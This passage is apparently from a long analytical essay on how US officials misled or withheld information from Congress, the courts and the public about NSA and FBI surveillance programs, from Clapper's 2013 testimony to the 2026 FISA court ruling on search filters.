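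It is uncertain what Clapper believed when he answered, but his later conduct is easier to judge. By Litt's account, he recognized the error within days, yet on June 6 he told a reporter that he stood by his testimony. On June 8 he defended the answer again on national television, even though he was discussing the phone records program there and secrecy no longer prevented him from admitting the mistake. His letter of apology ended by saying that when he makes a mistake, "I correct it," but he took more than three months to correct this one publicly, and did so only after a leak had exposed it.

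Wyden told Contorno in March 2014 that he did not find the claim of a misunderstanding credible, but that he was more troubled by the "conscious and deliberate decision not to correct the record". That decision needs an explanation even if Clapper's first answer was an honest mistake. Litt's explanation was that the program was classified.

### The law and the absence of charges

A prosecutor could have considered three federal crimes. Perjury requires intentionally false testimony under oath on a material matter. Verdict (2013), a legal commentary site, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory" is not enough. The false statements law does not require an oath, but the speaker must have known the statement was untrue. Obstruction of Congress requires an improper purpose, and it covers misleading statements and withheld information as well as lies. According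 to Verdict, obstruction would be easier to prove than perjury.

Clapper probably could not have been charged with perjury, because the official transcript does not show anyone swearing him in. Feinstein invites him to proceed, and he begins his statement. Representative Justin Amash nevertheless accused him of lying under oath, and news reports often repeated the phrase.

Intent would have been the main difficulty for the other charges. Prosecutors could have shown the jury that Clapper's office had the question a day early and played his remark about the "least most untruthful" answer. The defense would have had his letter and the testimony of Litt, who had seen Clapper's reaction when he learned of the mistake. Clapper's lawyers would also have disputed materiality. A false statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it, even if it does not, and they would have argued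 that he could not influence senators who already knew the truth. A jury could easily have had a reasonable doubt.

Several members of Congress wanted a prosecution anyway. Amash called for one on June 23, 2013. Representative James Sensenbrenner told *The Hill* that lying to Congress was a federal offense and that Clapper "ought to be fired and prosecuted for it". Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, whose members included Daniel Ellsberg and two former NSA officials turned critics of the agency, endorsed Sensenbrenner's demand. Senator Rand Paul said he would put Clapper and Snowden in the same jail cell, according to IVN (2018).

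Clapper kept his job, and the White House defended him. Its spokesman said that President Obama considered Clapper's answers to Congress "straight and direct", according to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*. In January 2014 Obama told CNN that Clapper should have been more careful but had felt "caught between a rock and a hard place".

The Justice Department never charged Clapper, and the five-year limit for doing so ran out in March 2018. The Washington Examiner's *James Clapper avoids charges for ‘clearly erroneous’ surveillance testimony* described "apparent inaction" by the department. The law professor Jonathan Turley had predicted that a failure to charge Clapper would prove some people in Washington to be above the law. But his *Happy Anniversary To Washington’s “Least Untruthful” Witness* (2018) also cited a 2007 study by P.J. Meitl that found only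 six people convicted of perjury or related charges for lying to Congress. The lack of a charge was therefore normal and need not mean that prosecutors gave Clapper special protection. Because such convictions are so rare, an official deciding how to answer a difficult question has little reason to fear prosecution.

### Who was deceived

Like Elizabeth Goitein, Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought Clapper had misled the public and not the committee. In *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, he argued that lying usually involves an intent to deceive, and that Clapper could not have intended to deceive members who already knew the answer.

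Aftergood also blamed the committee. After Clapper's answer, its members could either reveal classified information to correct him or leave the public misinformed. They chose secrecy over an accurate public record, as critics accused Clapper of doing. Aftergood concluded that readers could no longer just assume the committee's unclassified statements and publications were accurate.

It is fair to criticize the committee, which received much less blame than Clapper did. Eleven senators attended the hearing, and the printed transcript includes the exchange without a correction. When a television interviewer asked Feinstein about the exchange on June 9, she said that there was "no more direct or honest person than Jim Clapper" and that a person can misunderstand a question. Even if Clapper misunderstood, that does not explain why her committee left the answer uncorrected for three months. Wyden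 at least pressed Clapper's office in private, but he too did not tell the public that the answer was wrong until after the leak.

Some members of the committee may not have known about the program when Clapper testified. Litt wrote that "every member of the committee was already aware" of it, and Aftergood accepted this. But Senator Jim Inhofe, whom the transcript lists as an ex officio member, said he had learned about the program from the news. He is a small exception, because he did not attend the hearing and ex officio members have no vote. Two of the full members, Martin Heinrich and Angus King, had joined the Senate only that January. They may have been briefed by March, but the only evidence that they were is Litt's general assurance.

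A more important problem is that the committee had only 15 full members, which leaves 85 other senators and the whole House. Many of them had not read the classified briefing papers, or had never had the chance. Those who watched the March 12 hearing heard the country's senior intelligence official deny that a program for mass collection of Americans' data existed. Amash joked that October about the questions members were reduced to asking, such as "Does the government have a cyborg army?" (The Nation). For legislators guessing in this way, the denial would have been a sensible reason to rule out such a program rather than ask for a briefing on it.

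Mitchell asked Clapper in June whether senators outside the intelligence committees knew what they were voting on. He said "I trust so" and cited the briefings and papers that officials had provided on the law behind Section 702, but this did not answer the concern about Section 215.

Aftergood was right that Clapper did not fool most of the committee, but that does not clear Clapper of misleading Congress. The practical harm was limited because Congress did not vote on renewing Section 215 between the hearing and Snowden's leak. Without the leak, the denial could still have been on the record when the law came up for renewal in 2015, and legislators without access to the briefings would have had good reason to rely on it.

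### What Clapper and the committee could have done

Some people think Wyden was at fault for asking at all. Bob Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, told Contorno that the senator had forced Clapper either to lie or to disclose secrets. Outside the Beltway's *James Clapper Not Charged with Lying to Congress* agreed that he should never have faced the question. But Clapper and his staff had several ways to avoid a false answer without describing any program:

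- They could have asked Wyden not to raise the subject in public. He said later that he would have dropped the question if they had.
- Clapper could have offered to answer in the closed session, which was due to start within minutes.
- He could have repeated Alexander's reply of November 2012, that a complete answer would include classified information.
- After the hearing, he could have withdrawn the answer in an unclassified note saying that he should not have addressed the subject in public.

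The committee had options too:

- Feinstein could have moved the question to the closed session, since she had asked members to avoid questions of this kind.
- The committee could have announced that the hearing record contained errors and that nobody should rely on it. Aftergood suggested this.
- It could have put a classified correction in its secure offices for other senators to read, as it had done with the briefing papers.

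Turner objected that anyone watching a refusal, including an enemy, would hear it as "Oh yes, but I wish you wouldn't ask the question". That is a real drawback, and a reason for officials to refuse such questions routinely, even when the true answer is harmless. The drawback was small in this case because Alexander had already refused to answer the same question in a public letter. Officials had also said more in public before. In July 2011 Matthew Olsen, then the NSA's top lawyer, confirmed at a public hearing that parts of surveillance law had secret interpretations. Olsen was on the witness panel with Clapper in March 2013.

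Withdrawing a flat denial would have revealed more than refusing to answer in the first place, because people would have asked what was wrong with the denial. Aftergood's general notice would have reduced that risk because it would not have had to identify the error, and six officials had testified for nearly two hours about subjects from Syria to cyberattacks.

### Clapper on openness and Snowden on Clapper

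Clapper opened his 2013 testimony by objecting to answering questions in public at all. At the same committee's next open hearing on threats, in January 2014, he argued for transparency. He said Americans might be more willing to accept surveillance programs if they knew more about them, and that if they still objected, the agencies would do their best with "reduced capacities" (Aftergood).

Snowden said in June 2013 that a "continuing litany of lies from senior officials to Congress" had helped compel him to act, and he named Clapper as an example (Vermont Public (2013)). Clapper's March testimony may have strengthened Snowden's resolve to leak the documents, but it cannot have prompted his first steps. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee report dated his first mass downloads of classified documents to July 2012, eight months before the hearing. The committee was hostile to Snowden, and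 he disputed its report, but Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who published the documents, has also written that Snowden first contacted him anonymously in December 2012.

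## What the Supreme Court was told about notice to defendants

Two weeks before Clapper's Senate testimony, the Supreme Court dismissed the main constitutional challenge to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. The government's lawyers had told the justices that people prosecuted with evidence from this surveillance had to receive notice and could then challenge the surveillance in court. The law did require notice, but no defendant had received it by the time the justices heard the case in October 2012, more than four years after Congress passed Section 702.

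### The lawsuit and the problem of standing

Four lawyers and nine organizations, including Human Rights Watch and *The Nation* magazine, sued to challenge Section 702 on July 10, 2008, the day it became law. They regularly called and emailed people abroad whom the NSA might want to monitor, such as terrorism suspects and political activists, and they believed the agency would collect their side of the conversations too. They said they would have to travel long distances to hold some conversations in person.

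A federal court can decide whether a law is constitutional only if the person suing has "standing", which roughly means that the law has injured the person or is about to, and that the court can provide a remedy. The government argued that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could not meet that test because the NSA kept its targets secret, so they could only guess whether it was targeting their contacts. A district court dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit revived it in 2011 in an opinion by Judge Gerard Lynch, who later ruled against the phone records program.

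Under the government's position, even people with good reason to expect monitoring could not sue. It was hard to see who could, and the courts might never hear a challenge from anyone the NSA had monitored.

### The assurance

Solicitor General Donald Verrilli represented the government before the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's 2012 *Brief for the Petitioners* said that if the government meant to use information "obtained or derived from" Section 702 surveillance against someone in court, "it must provide advance notice of its intent to the tribunal and the person". That person could then challenge the surveillance.

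Soon after Verrilli began his oral argument on October 29, 2012, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked, "is there anybody who has standing?" According to the Supreme Court's transcript, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2012), he gave as examples a person who "gets notice that the government intends to introduce information in a proceeding against them" and a company ordered to assist with the surveillance. He cited a real case of a company objecting, under the law that preceded Section 702, but in that exchange he offered no real case of a defendant receiving notice, even after Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg told him, "I see the theoretical possibility, but I don't see a real person."

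The Court ruled 5–4 for the government on February 26, 2013. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion repeated the assurance almost word for word, as Jameel Jaffer and Patrick Toomey, two of the plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out on the legal site Just Security. Alito wrote that the government must give advance notice and that "the affected person may challenge the lawfulness of the acquisition".

The majority might have reached the same result without the assurance. At oral argument, Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined Alito's opinion, said that in some past cases nobody had standing, and that the Court had taken this as proof that the matter was "none of our business". But the assurance made the decision easier to defend, because the majority could rule that these plaintiffs lacked standing without accepting that nobody affected by Section 702 could challenge it.

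### What prosecutors were doing

Whether a defendant received notice depended on how the Justice Department interpreted "derived from." Jamshid Muhtorov's case, as DLA Piper (2022) describes it, shows why the phrase mattered. While monitoring a foreigner abroad under Section 702, the government collected some of that person's messages with Muhtorov, who lived in the United States. It used them to persuade the surveillance court to approve an individual order against Muhtorov. Surveillance under that order produced the emails and phone calls that prosecutors used to charge and convict him.

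Prosecutors in such cases told the defendant about the individual order but did not mention Section 702. The defendant could challenge the order without knowing that the government had relied on warrantless surveillance to get it. The department later described its practice in a case against another defendant, Mohamed Mohamud, in a passage quoted by King (2014), in *United States v. Mohamud*. By that account, the route from the surveillance to the evidence determined whether the department recognized a duty to disclose Section 702:

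| How Section 702 material led to the evidence | Duty to disclose Section 702 |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors used the collected message itself | Always recognized |
| The message supported an ordinary search warrant, which produced the evidence | Always recognized |
| The message supported an individual surveillance court order, which produced the evidence | Not recognized until 2013 |

The department said that it "had not considered the particular question" in the last row until recent months. This claim is hard to accept because the second and third rows are similar. In both, the government uses warrantless surveillance to get a judge's permission for a further search or wiretap, and then uses what it finds. emptywheel (2014) argued that the government had been using two definitions of the same words. The Intercept's *DOJ Still Ducking Scrutiny After Misleading Supreme Court on Surveillance*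 (2014) added that the department had offered no sworn statement or internal document to support its account.

Officials had earlier given a somewhat different explanation. In October 2013 they told the *New York Times* that lawyers in the department's National Security Division had thought notice was necessary only when prosecutors used a call or email collected directly under the program. emptywheel's *12 Years Later, DOJ Is Still Struggling Through Dragnet Discovery Issues* (2013) quotes the *Times* story. In this account the lawyers had read the law narrowly, rather than never having considered the question, which also conflicts with the second row of the table. Both explanations could be partly true if prosecutors kept using their standard notice for surveillance court orders after 2008 without asking whether the new law required them to add anything. That is a guess, and the department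 has not published the records that would settle it.

### How the gap came to light

Senator Dianne Feinstein exposed the gap by accident in December 2012, when the Senate debated renewing Section 702 while the Supreme Court was still considering the case. She argued for renewal by listing terrorism cases, including plots against the Capitol, New York City and the Saudi ambassador, and said that they "show the program has worked". Reason's *DOJ Stops Hiding Its Use of Warrantless Wiretaps, Making Constitutional Challenges Possible* quotes her speech. If she was right, the people charged in those cases might have been entitled to notice, but none had received it.

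Defense lawyers in two of the cases, in Fort Lauderdale and Chicago, asked prosecutors whether they were using evidence from warrantless surveillance. The prosecutors replied that they did not have to say. Verrilli had led the Supreme Court to expect the opposite, and the *Times* reported the contradiction on June 7, 2013.

Verrilli read the article and asked the National Security Division for an explanation. Its lawyers had checked his briefs and helped him practice for the argument, according to the *Times* account quoted in Blackman's *Charlie Savage Has Inside Baseball* (2013). They told him there had been a misunderstanding. Verrilli argued that the department had no legal basis for withholding notice, and lawyers from several agencies eventually agreed with him. Senator Martin Heinrich later described the dispute as "months and months of discussion and debate" when he questioned John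 Carlin, the division's acting head, at a hearing covered by emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2014).

The *Times* story appeared two days after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order, so the dispute unfolded while surveillance dominated the news. That may have helped Verrilli win. But the contradiction came to light without leaked documents, through a senator's public speech, two ordinary requests by defense lawyers and a reporter who compared the replies with the Supreme Court brief.

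### The first notices

On October 25, 2013, prosecutors notified Muhtorov that they intended to use evidence obtained or derived from Section 702 surveillance. He was the first person to receive such a notice, according to the ACLU's *U.S. v. Muhtorov*. Muhtorov, a permanent resident from Uzbekistan, had led a regional branch of a human rights organization there. Wakeman (2013) reports in *U.S. Notifies Criminal Defendant of Its Intention To Use FISA Information* that prosecutors accused him of planning to travel abroad to join the Islamic Jihad Union, a militant group, and of using the word "wedding" as code for an attack.

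Muhtorov's trial was still ahead, so he could ask the judge to exclude the evidence, and he did in January 2014. His co-defendant, Bakhtiyor Jumaev, could not. According to *United States v. Jumaev*, the government told Jumaev that he was not an "aggrieved person" for this surveillance, and only an aggrieved person may challenge it. The notice requirement therefore never covered everyone against whom the surveillance might be useful.

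Mohamud's notice came too late to help him at trial. The FBI had arrested him in 2010, at 19, after a sting operation in which he tried to set off what he thought was a car bomb in Portland, Oregon. Prosecutors told him at his first court appearance that they would use evidence from individual surveillance orders. A jury convicted him in January 2013, a month before the Supreme Court's decision, and he did not learn about the Section 702 surveillance until that November. He was awaiting trial, and should already have been notified, when Ginsburg said she could not see a real person who would be able to object.

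The Ninth Circuit upheld the use of the surveillance against Mohamud in 2016, and the Tenth Circuit ruled against Muhtorov in 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed Section 702. These rulings suggest that the government could probably have defended it in court if it had given notice from the start. Defendants got the kind of hearing Verrilli had described, but only after he forced the department to change its practice.

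### Whether anyone meant to mislead the Court

The evidence that Verrilli acted honestly is fairly strong. His opponents in the case accepted that he had, and Jaffer and Toomey wrote that he "did not know any of this at the time" and praised him for getting the policy changed. NPR's *Government Changes Policy On Warrantless Wiretap Defendants* (2013) reported that he was furious when he found out. If he had knowingly deceived the Court, he would have had little reason to start a fight inside the department that was bound to draw attention to the deception. However, most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and Verrilli had not publicly given his own version by February 2014.

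The National Security Division's lawyers, who knew how prosecutors handled notice and had read the brief, are harder to judge. The innocent explanation is that they saw nothing wrong with the sentence about notice because it quoted the statute, which they read narrowly. But the sentence was there to show that defendants would be able to sue, so a lawyer checking it should have told Verrilli that no defendant had yet received a notice.

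The less charitable explanation is that the silence was convenient. The department defeated the civil plaintiffs partly by pointing to defendants who could sue, while its own practice kept those defendants from learning that they could. Mohamud's lawyers argued that the policy was secret and deliberate. Prosecutors denied this in the Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for Full Discovery Regarding Surveillance* (2014), saying that their late notice "demonstrates good faith, not misconduct."

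Judge Garr King refused to let Mohamud's lawyers see the department's internal records on the decision, so they could not test the denial. The Ninth Circuit later noted King's finding that the late notice was not due to prosecutorial misconduct, and held that Mohamud had not shown that the delay had harmed his case, according to Justia's *United States v. Mohamud* (2016). King's finding concerned Mohamud's prosecution and did not settle why the lawyers who prepared Verrilli for the Supreme Court had failed to warn him.

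Most likely, Verrilli honestly passed on a misleading assurance from colleagues who were careless or preferred not to raise the problem. The justices had no practical way to detect this. Even if they judged his character correctly, they could still be misled, because he was vouching for something he had not seen himself. He had sensibly asked specialists to check his brief, but they came from the division responsible for the practice he was describing. He could have uncovered the problem by asking the division how many defendants had received a notice. The NSA's 2006 report to the surveillance court went wrong in a similar way, when a lawyer relied on a reviewer who deferred to him.

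### What the Court was not told about collection

The government also did not tell the Supreme Court that upstream collection took in messages that merely mentioned a target's address. Senators Udall, Wyden and Heinrich raised this omission, along with the notice problem, in a November 20, 2013 letter to Verrilli.

This omission was deliberate. The Department of Justice (2013) replied on December 24 that it had "acted appropriately" because the practice was classified and had no bearing on the legal question. The plaintiffs did not know who the targets were, so the department reasoned that they would also have been guessing if they claimed their messages mentioned one.

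Jaffer, who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, answered in Just Security that they would have argued instead that the NSA's scanning itself injured them. To find messages that mentioned a target, the NSA had to scan a great many that did not. The plaintiffs could have made this claim without knowing any target's name. It might have failed, but he was right that the judges should have decided that.

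The department had a duty to protect classified information and could not have described the practice in a public brief. But it could have filed a sealed one, as Jaffer pointed out. At the argument, Justice Stephen Breyer had asked why the government could not tell a judge privately whether it intended to use the new law to monitor one of the plaintiffs' clients. Verrilli replied that the plaintiffs first had to establish a case that the court could hear.

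### Whether the Court was corrected

In 2012 the Solicitor General's office corrected a statement it had made to the Supreme Court in *Nken v. Holder*, a deportation case. The office had said that the government had a "policy and practice" of helping people return to the United States if they won their appeals after being deported. Documents released later showed that this was an overstatement, and the office wrote to the Court to acknowledge that its filings had "suggested a more formal and structured process than existed at the time." Jaffer and Toomey urged Verrilli to send a similar letter about notice.

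Verrilli apparently never corrected what he had told the Court about notice to defendants. SCOTUSblog's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* lists one letter from the Solicitor General, dated January 2, 2013, five months before Verrilli began asking questions. The list of filings ends that April, so it may omit a later letter, but Jaffer was still calling for a correction in May 2014.

NPR reported in October 2013 that the administration said it had "unintentionally misled" the Court. But in its December letter to the senators, the department maintained that it had nothing to correct and called the sentence in its brief "an accurate statement of the law". The sentence was accurate, because it described what the government must do and did not claim that the government was doing it. Some critics missed this distinction and wrote that the department had told the Court it was giving notice.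 But Sotomayor had asked whether anybody could sue, and a judge who hears from the government's own lawyer that the law requires notice will naturally assume that the government is giving it.

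## Reporting to the court and Congress after the reforms, 2015 to 2026

The surveillance court has a rule for the situation Verrilli faced after he learned about the missing notices. Since November 2010, Rule 13 has required the government to tell the judge immediately, in writing, when it discovers that a filing misstated or omitted a material fact. The government must report violations of the court's orders just as quickly. The rule helps only if someone in the government notices the error and considers it material.

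The USA Freedom Act of 2015 gave the court a panel of at least five outside lawyers. A judge should normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. These lawyers can dispute the government's reading of a law, but they depend largely on the government for the facts about how a system works.

The act also requires the DNI to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and to publish as much of them as practicable. Officials may black out secrets or, if national security requires it, publish a summary instead. Congress later set a 180-day deadline. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that Congress had clearly meant to stop the court's decisions from staying secret, but that a later federal court ruling had weakened the requirement.

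### The October 2016 disclosure

Upstream collection could bring in bundles of unrelated messages, so a 2011 rule barred NSA analysts from searching that data with Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers.

On September 26, 2016, the government asked the court to renew Section 702 collection, and the court had 30 days to decide. At a hearing on October 4, officials did not mention that the NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had been reviewing analysts' searches. The reviews had found that analysts were breaking the rule on searches much more often than the government had told the court. The government disclosed this orally on October 24 and in writing on October 26, the day of the court's deadline.

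At a hearing the same day, the court attributed the silence on October 4 to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". Judge Rosemary Collyer recorded both remarks in her opinion of April 26, 2017. The government blamed human error and system design. Some search tools included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Early results from further reviews suggested that the violations were widespread in every period examined.

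The word "institutional" suggests that the court was criticizing the agency, not accusing any particular official of lying. The officials at the hearing may not have known about the reviews, or they may have wanted to wait for firmer results. The NSA later said publicly that the violations were not willful and that it had reported them to the court and Congress, which is true. Its own staff had also found them. But Rule 13 does not let the government wait until it fully understands a problem. If officials had kept quiet for a few more days, the court could have approved another year of searches believing that analysts mostly followed the rule.

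The court instead extended its review twice, which gave it the kind of leverage Bates had used in 2011. On March 30, 2017, the government proposed to end "about" collection, so that upstream collection would take in only internet messages to or from a target. The NSA would also delete most of the upstream internet data it already held. PCLOB had reported in 2014 that the NSA could not try to collect all of a target's own messages without some "about" collection, and the NSA now accepted that it would lose some of those messages. Mike Masnick, who criticizes the program at Techdirt, welcomed the change. Congress prohibited "about" collection in 2024.

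The DNI's office published Collyer's opinion on May 11, 2017, fifteen days after she signed it. The public had waited 22 months for Bates's 2011 opinion, and got it only after a leak. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2017, so members of Congress had more than seven months to read about the violations before the renewal deadline.

### The deleted call records

Even under the narrower system that replaced bulk collection of phone records in 2015, the NSA received about 534 million records from phone companies in 2017, counting duplicates, while it was pursuing 40 targets.

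On June 28, 2018, the NSA announced that it had begun deleting every record it had received under the new system since 2015. Several months earlier, its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from phone companies. The data included records the agency had no authority to receive. The NSA said it was deleting everything because it could not separate these records from the rest. It had told the congressional committees, PCLOB and the Justice Department, which informed the court.

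The NSA behaved much better here than it had over the alert list. Its own analysts noticed the problem, it told its overseers, and it made a public statement five weeks after the deletion began, without being prompted by a leak. It also gave up records it could lawfully have kept if it had been able to identify them. But the statement did not disclose which companies had sent the records or how many people were affected, and deleting the data made these facts harder to establish later.

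The NSA said in the announcement that the cause of the problem had been addressed for future records, but in October 2018 it again received records it was not entitled to. The public learned this in June 2019 from documents the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit. The NSA may have fixed the first fault and then encountered a different one. Still, it had volunteered the first problem to the public but did not volunteer the second, which cast doubt on its announced fix.

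The public also learned indirectly that the program had stopped. In March 2019 a Republican congressional aide, Luke Murry, mentioned on a podcast that the NSA had not used it for months. That August, Dan Coats, the DNI, confirmed in a letter to Congress that the NSA had suspended the program, citing its limited value, its cost and problems with the data, but he asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent. In February 2020 PCLOB reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI did not already have. Congress let the authority expire the next month.

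Coats told legislators that the NSA was not using the power he was asking for, so Congress knew the main facts before it had to decide.

### The March 2026 ruling on search filters

The dispute over search filters began at the FBI and concerned what counts as a search. Agencies store messages collected under Section 702 in databases. Before FBI staff search those databases for an American's messages, they must record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the searches. Congress wrote these requirements into law in April 2024.

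The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 of a tool that bypassed their oversight. The "Advanced Filter Function" let users retrieve the messages of people who had been in contact with foreign targets. The FBI did not count or audit these retrievals as searches for Americans.

An FBI analyst could open a foreign target's messages and use a filter to show only those exchanged with a man in Ohio. This would bring up the man's messages just as a search for his name would, but nobody would have to record the reason. The analyst could describe it as sorting the results of an earlier search. The Justice Department concluded that using the filter "resulted in queries of raw information", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The department also found that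 the government lacked the records to tell whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI turned the tool off in early 2025.

The NSA had made a similar distinction in 2006, when it decided that comparing phone numbers with incoming records was not the same as searching its archive.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated March 18, 2025, discussed the FBI's filter. ODNI (2025) released a redacted version on September 12, 178 days later and just within the time limit.

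On March 17, 2026, the court approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to filters used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The *New York Times* reported on April 9 that the agencies had to "re-engineer" the tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans' information (quoted in The American Prospect, 2026). The Brennan Center, which had to rely on press reports, wrote that the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the first, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval.

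The limited public evidence suggests that the government was reasonably open with the judge. The administration sent members of Congress unclassified talking points that mentioned the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities, which implies that officials had described the tools to the court and asked it to accept them. They may sincerely have disagreed with the judge about the meaning of "search". The Justice Department appealed, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). But outsiders cannot tell how long the agencies had used the filters before the judge heard about them.

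The filters also cast doubt on figures the government gave Congress. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the FBI told Congress in March that it had searched for Americans' communications more than 7,000 times in 2025. The DNI's statistical report followed on April 1, two weeks after the ruling. Elizabeth Goitein told The American Prospect that such figures leave out an unknown number of searches made through filters. If so, the reported improvement in the FBI's compliance is also doubtful, because nobody had audited those searches.

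### What members of Congress could read

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, and the administration wanted Congress to extend it for 18 months without changes. The Justice Department had given Congress the classified ruling earlier that month. Demand Progress, which campaigns to change the law, complained that "virtually none" of the members had access to the ruling. That may be an exaggeration, but Senator Ron Wyden also thought most of his colleagues knew too little and wrote classified letters to inform them.

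| Document | Who could read it | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling itself | Some members of Congress, in classified form | April |
| The administration's talking points | Members of Congress; reporters also obtained them | April |
| Wyden's letter about a different secret legal interpretation | Members and cleared staff, through House Security | April |
| Wyden's letter about the ruling | Senators and cleared staff, at Senate Security | June 3 |

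The talking points used mild language, stating that the court had determined that the government's approach "could present deficiencies" and that the administration was working "expeditiously to understand the mission impact". In an open letter to colleagues on April 13, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had found "major compliance problems" affecting Americans' constitutional rights and that the administration had not fixed them.

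Both descriptions could be accurate, since a judge reviewing proposed procedures might write about both what could go wrong and what already had. Wyden had access to the ruling but was campaigning to change the law, while the administration was campaigning to keep it unchanged. A member of Congress who had not read the ruling could not judge which description was closer to it.

On April 30 the Senate considered extending the law for 45 days. Wyden wanted the extension to require the government to publish the ruling quickly, but Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, objected. Instead, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, told the DNI and the acting Attorney General in a letter that they expected publication within 15 days, "to inform the Senate debate". The letter appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion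 Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

The letter was not binding, and the administration let May 15 pass without publishing the ruling, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, also from the senator's office. The DNI's office had not answered The American Prospect's question about whether the ruling would be out in time. On June 3, with another vote possible that week, Wyden (2026) told senators that they and their cleared staff could read his classified account of the court's findings.

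Other members were in a better position than those who had voted on Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. They knew that a ruling existed and roughly what it concerned, so they could ask about it. But they knew this partly from press reports, and the detailed explanation available to senators came from one of the program's critics. In 2009, the Justice Department had at least written a paper for all members.

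Wyden's other letter concerned a legal interpretation that he said several administrations had relied on and that he said directly affected Americans' privacy. Some reporters confused it with the March ruling, but sources told Mother Jones that it came from a different classified opinion. Goitein thought members of Congress should take the warning seriously because Wyden had been right about Section 215. That is a good reason to read his letter, but the public can't read it or assess his claim.

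The 2024 law entitles certain members of Congress to attend the surveillance court's proceedings and hear the government's account for themselves. The Justice Department issued procedures for their attendance in November 2024, under President Biden. A year later Grassley and Durbin (2025), the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the Attorney General to object to the procedures. They argued that the law "plainly and unequivocally" gave those members a right to attend any proceeding.

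### The missed deadline and the lapse of Section 702

The ruling was still secret when Section 702 expired on June 12, but the law lapsed mainly for other reasons. Democrats had turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Masnick blamed Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill.

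The 180-day deadline for publishing the ruling passed on September 13. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, pointed out that Jay Clayton, by then DNI, was responsible for releasing it. In October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the ruling that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on November 24 after the DNI's office failed to respond. The ruling was then 72 days overdue, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

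The reasons the administration could give for publishing nothing are weak. It gave Congress the ruling within weeks, some of the ruling may describe methods that foreign targets should not learn about, and the appeal might have complicated the review. But officials can redact an opinion, and the same office published the 2025 opinion on a similar filter within the limit. The delay spared the administration public criticism while it was asking for a renewal, which is a plausible motive, but there is no public evidence that officials withheld the ruling for that reason.

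Section 702 collection has continued despite the lapse because the court's approval runs until March 17, 2027. EPIC describes the March 2026 order, which the public cannot read, as the only legal document keeping the program running.

In November, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress took office in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Sledge reported on November 20 that Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewing the law before January without major changes.

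## How the cases compare in cause, intent and who found the error

In each of these eleven cases, officials left an overseer or the public with a wrong or incomplete picture of a surveillance program.

| Who heard what | Kind of failure | How long it stood | Who found it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court: the internet program collected only metadata | Inaccurate description | 2004–2009 | The government, after the court ordered checks | Collection stopped for a time |
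| Public and most of Congress: Section 215 worked like a grand jury subpoena | Omission, restricted access | 2006–2013 | Snowden | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Surveillance court: the numbers on the alert list met its standard | Inaccurate description | August 2006–January 2009 | Justice Department lawyers | Court approval of each search for six months |
| Surveillance court: upstream collection took individual messages | Inaccurate description | 2008–2011 under Section 702, and in earlier filings from 2006 | The NSA, which told Justice Department lawyers | Tighter rules and a purge of old data |
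| Congress: bulk internet records were vital | Inaccurate description | 2009–2011 | Senators Wyden and Udall | The NSA ended the program |
| Supreme Court: defendants had to receive notice | Omission | October 2012–October 2013, apparently never corrected | Defense lawyers and a reporter | Prosecutors began giving notice |
| Public and most of Congress: the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans | False statement, late correction | March–June 2013 | Wyden at once, the public through Snowden | Clapper apologized |
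| Public and Congress: the programs contributed in 54 terrorism cases | Omission | June–July 2013 | Senator Leahy | Nothing |
| Surveillance court: analysts seldom broke the rule on searching for Americans | Late correction | 20 days after an October 2016 hearing | The NSA's inspector general and compliance office | The NSA gave up "about" collection |
| Congress: totals of FBI searches, without those made through a filter | Omission | Unknown start to August 2024 | Justice Department overseers | The FBI turned the tool off |
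| Public and most of Congress: little about the March 2026 ruling | Restricted access | Since April 2026 | Reporters | A lawsuit |

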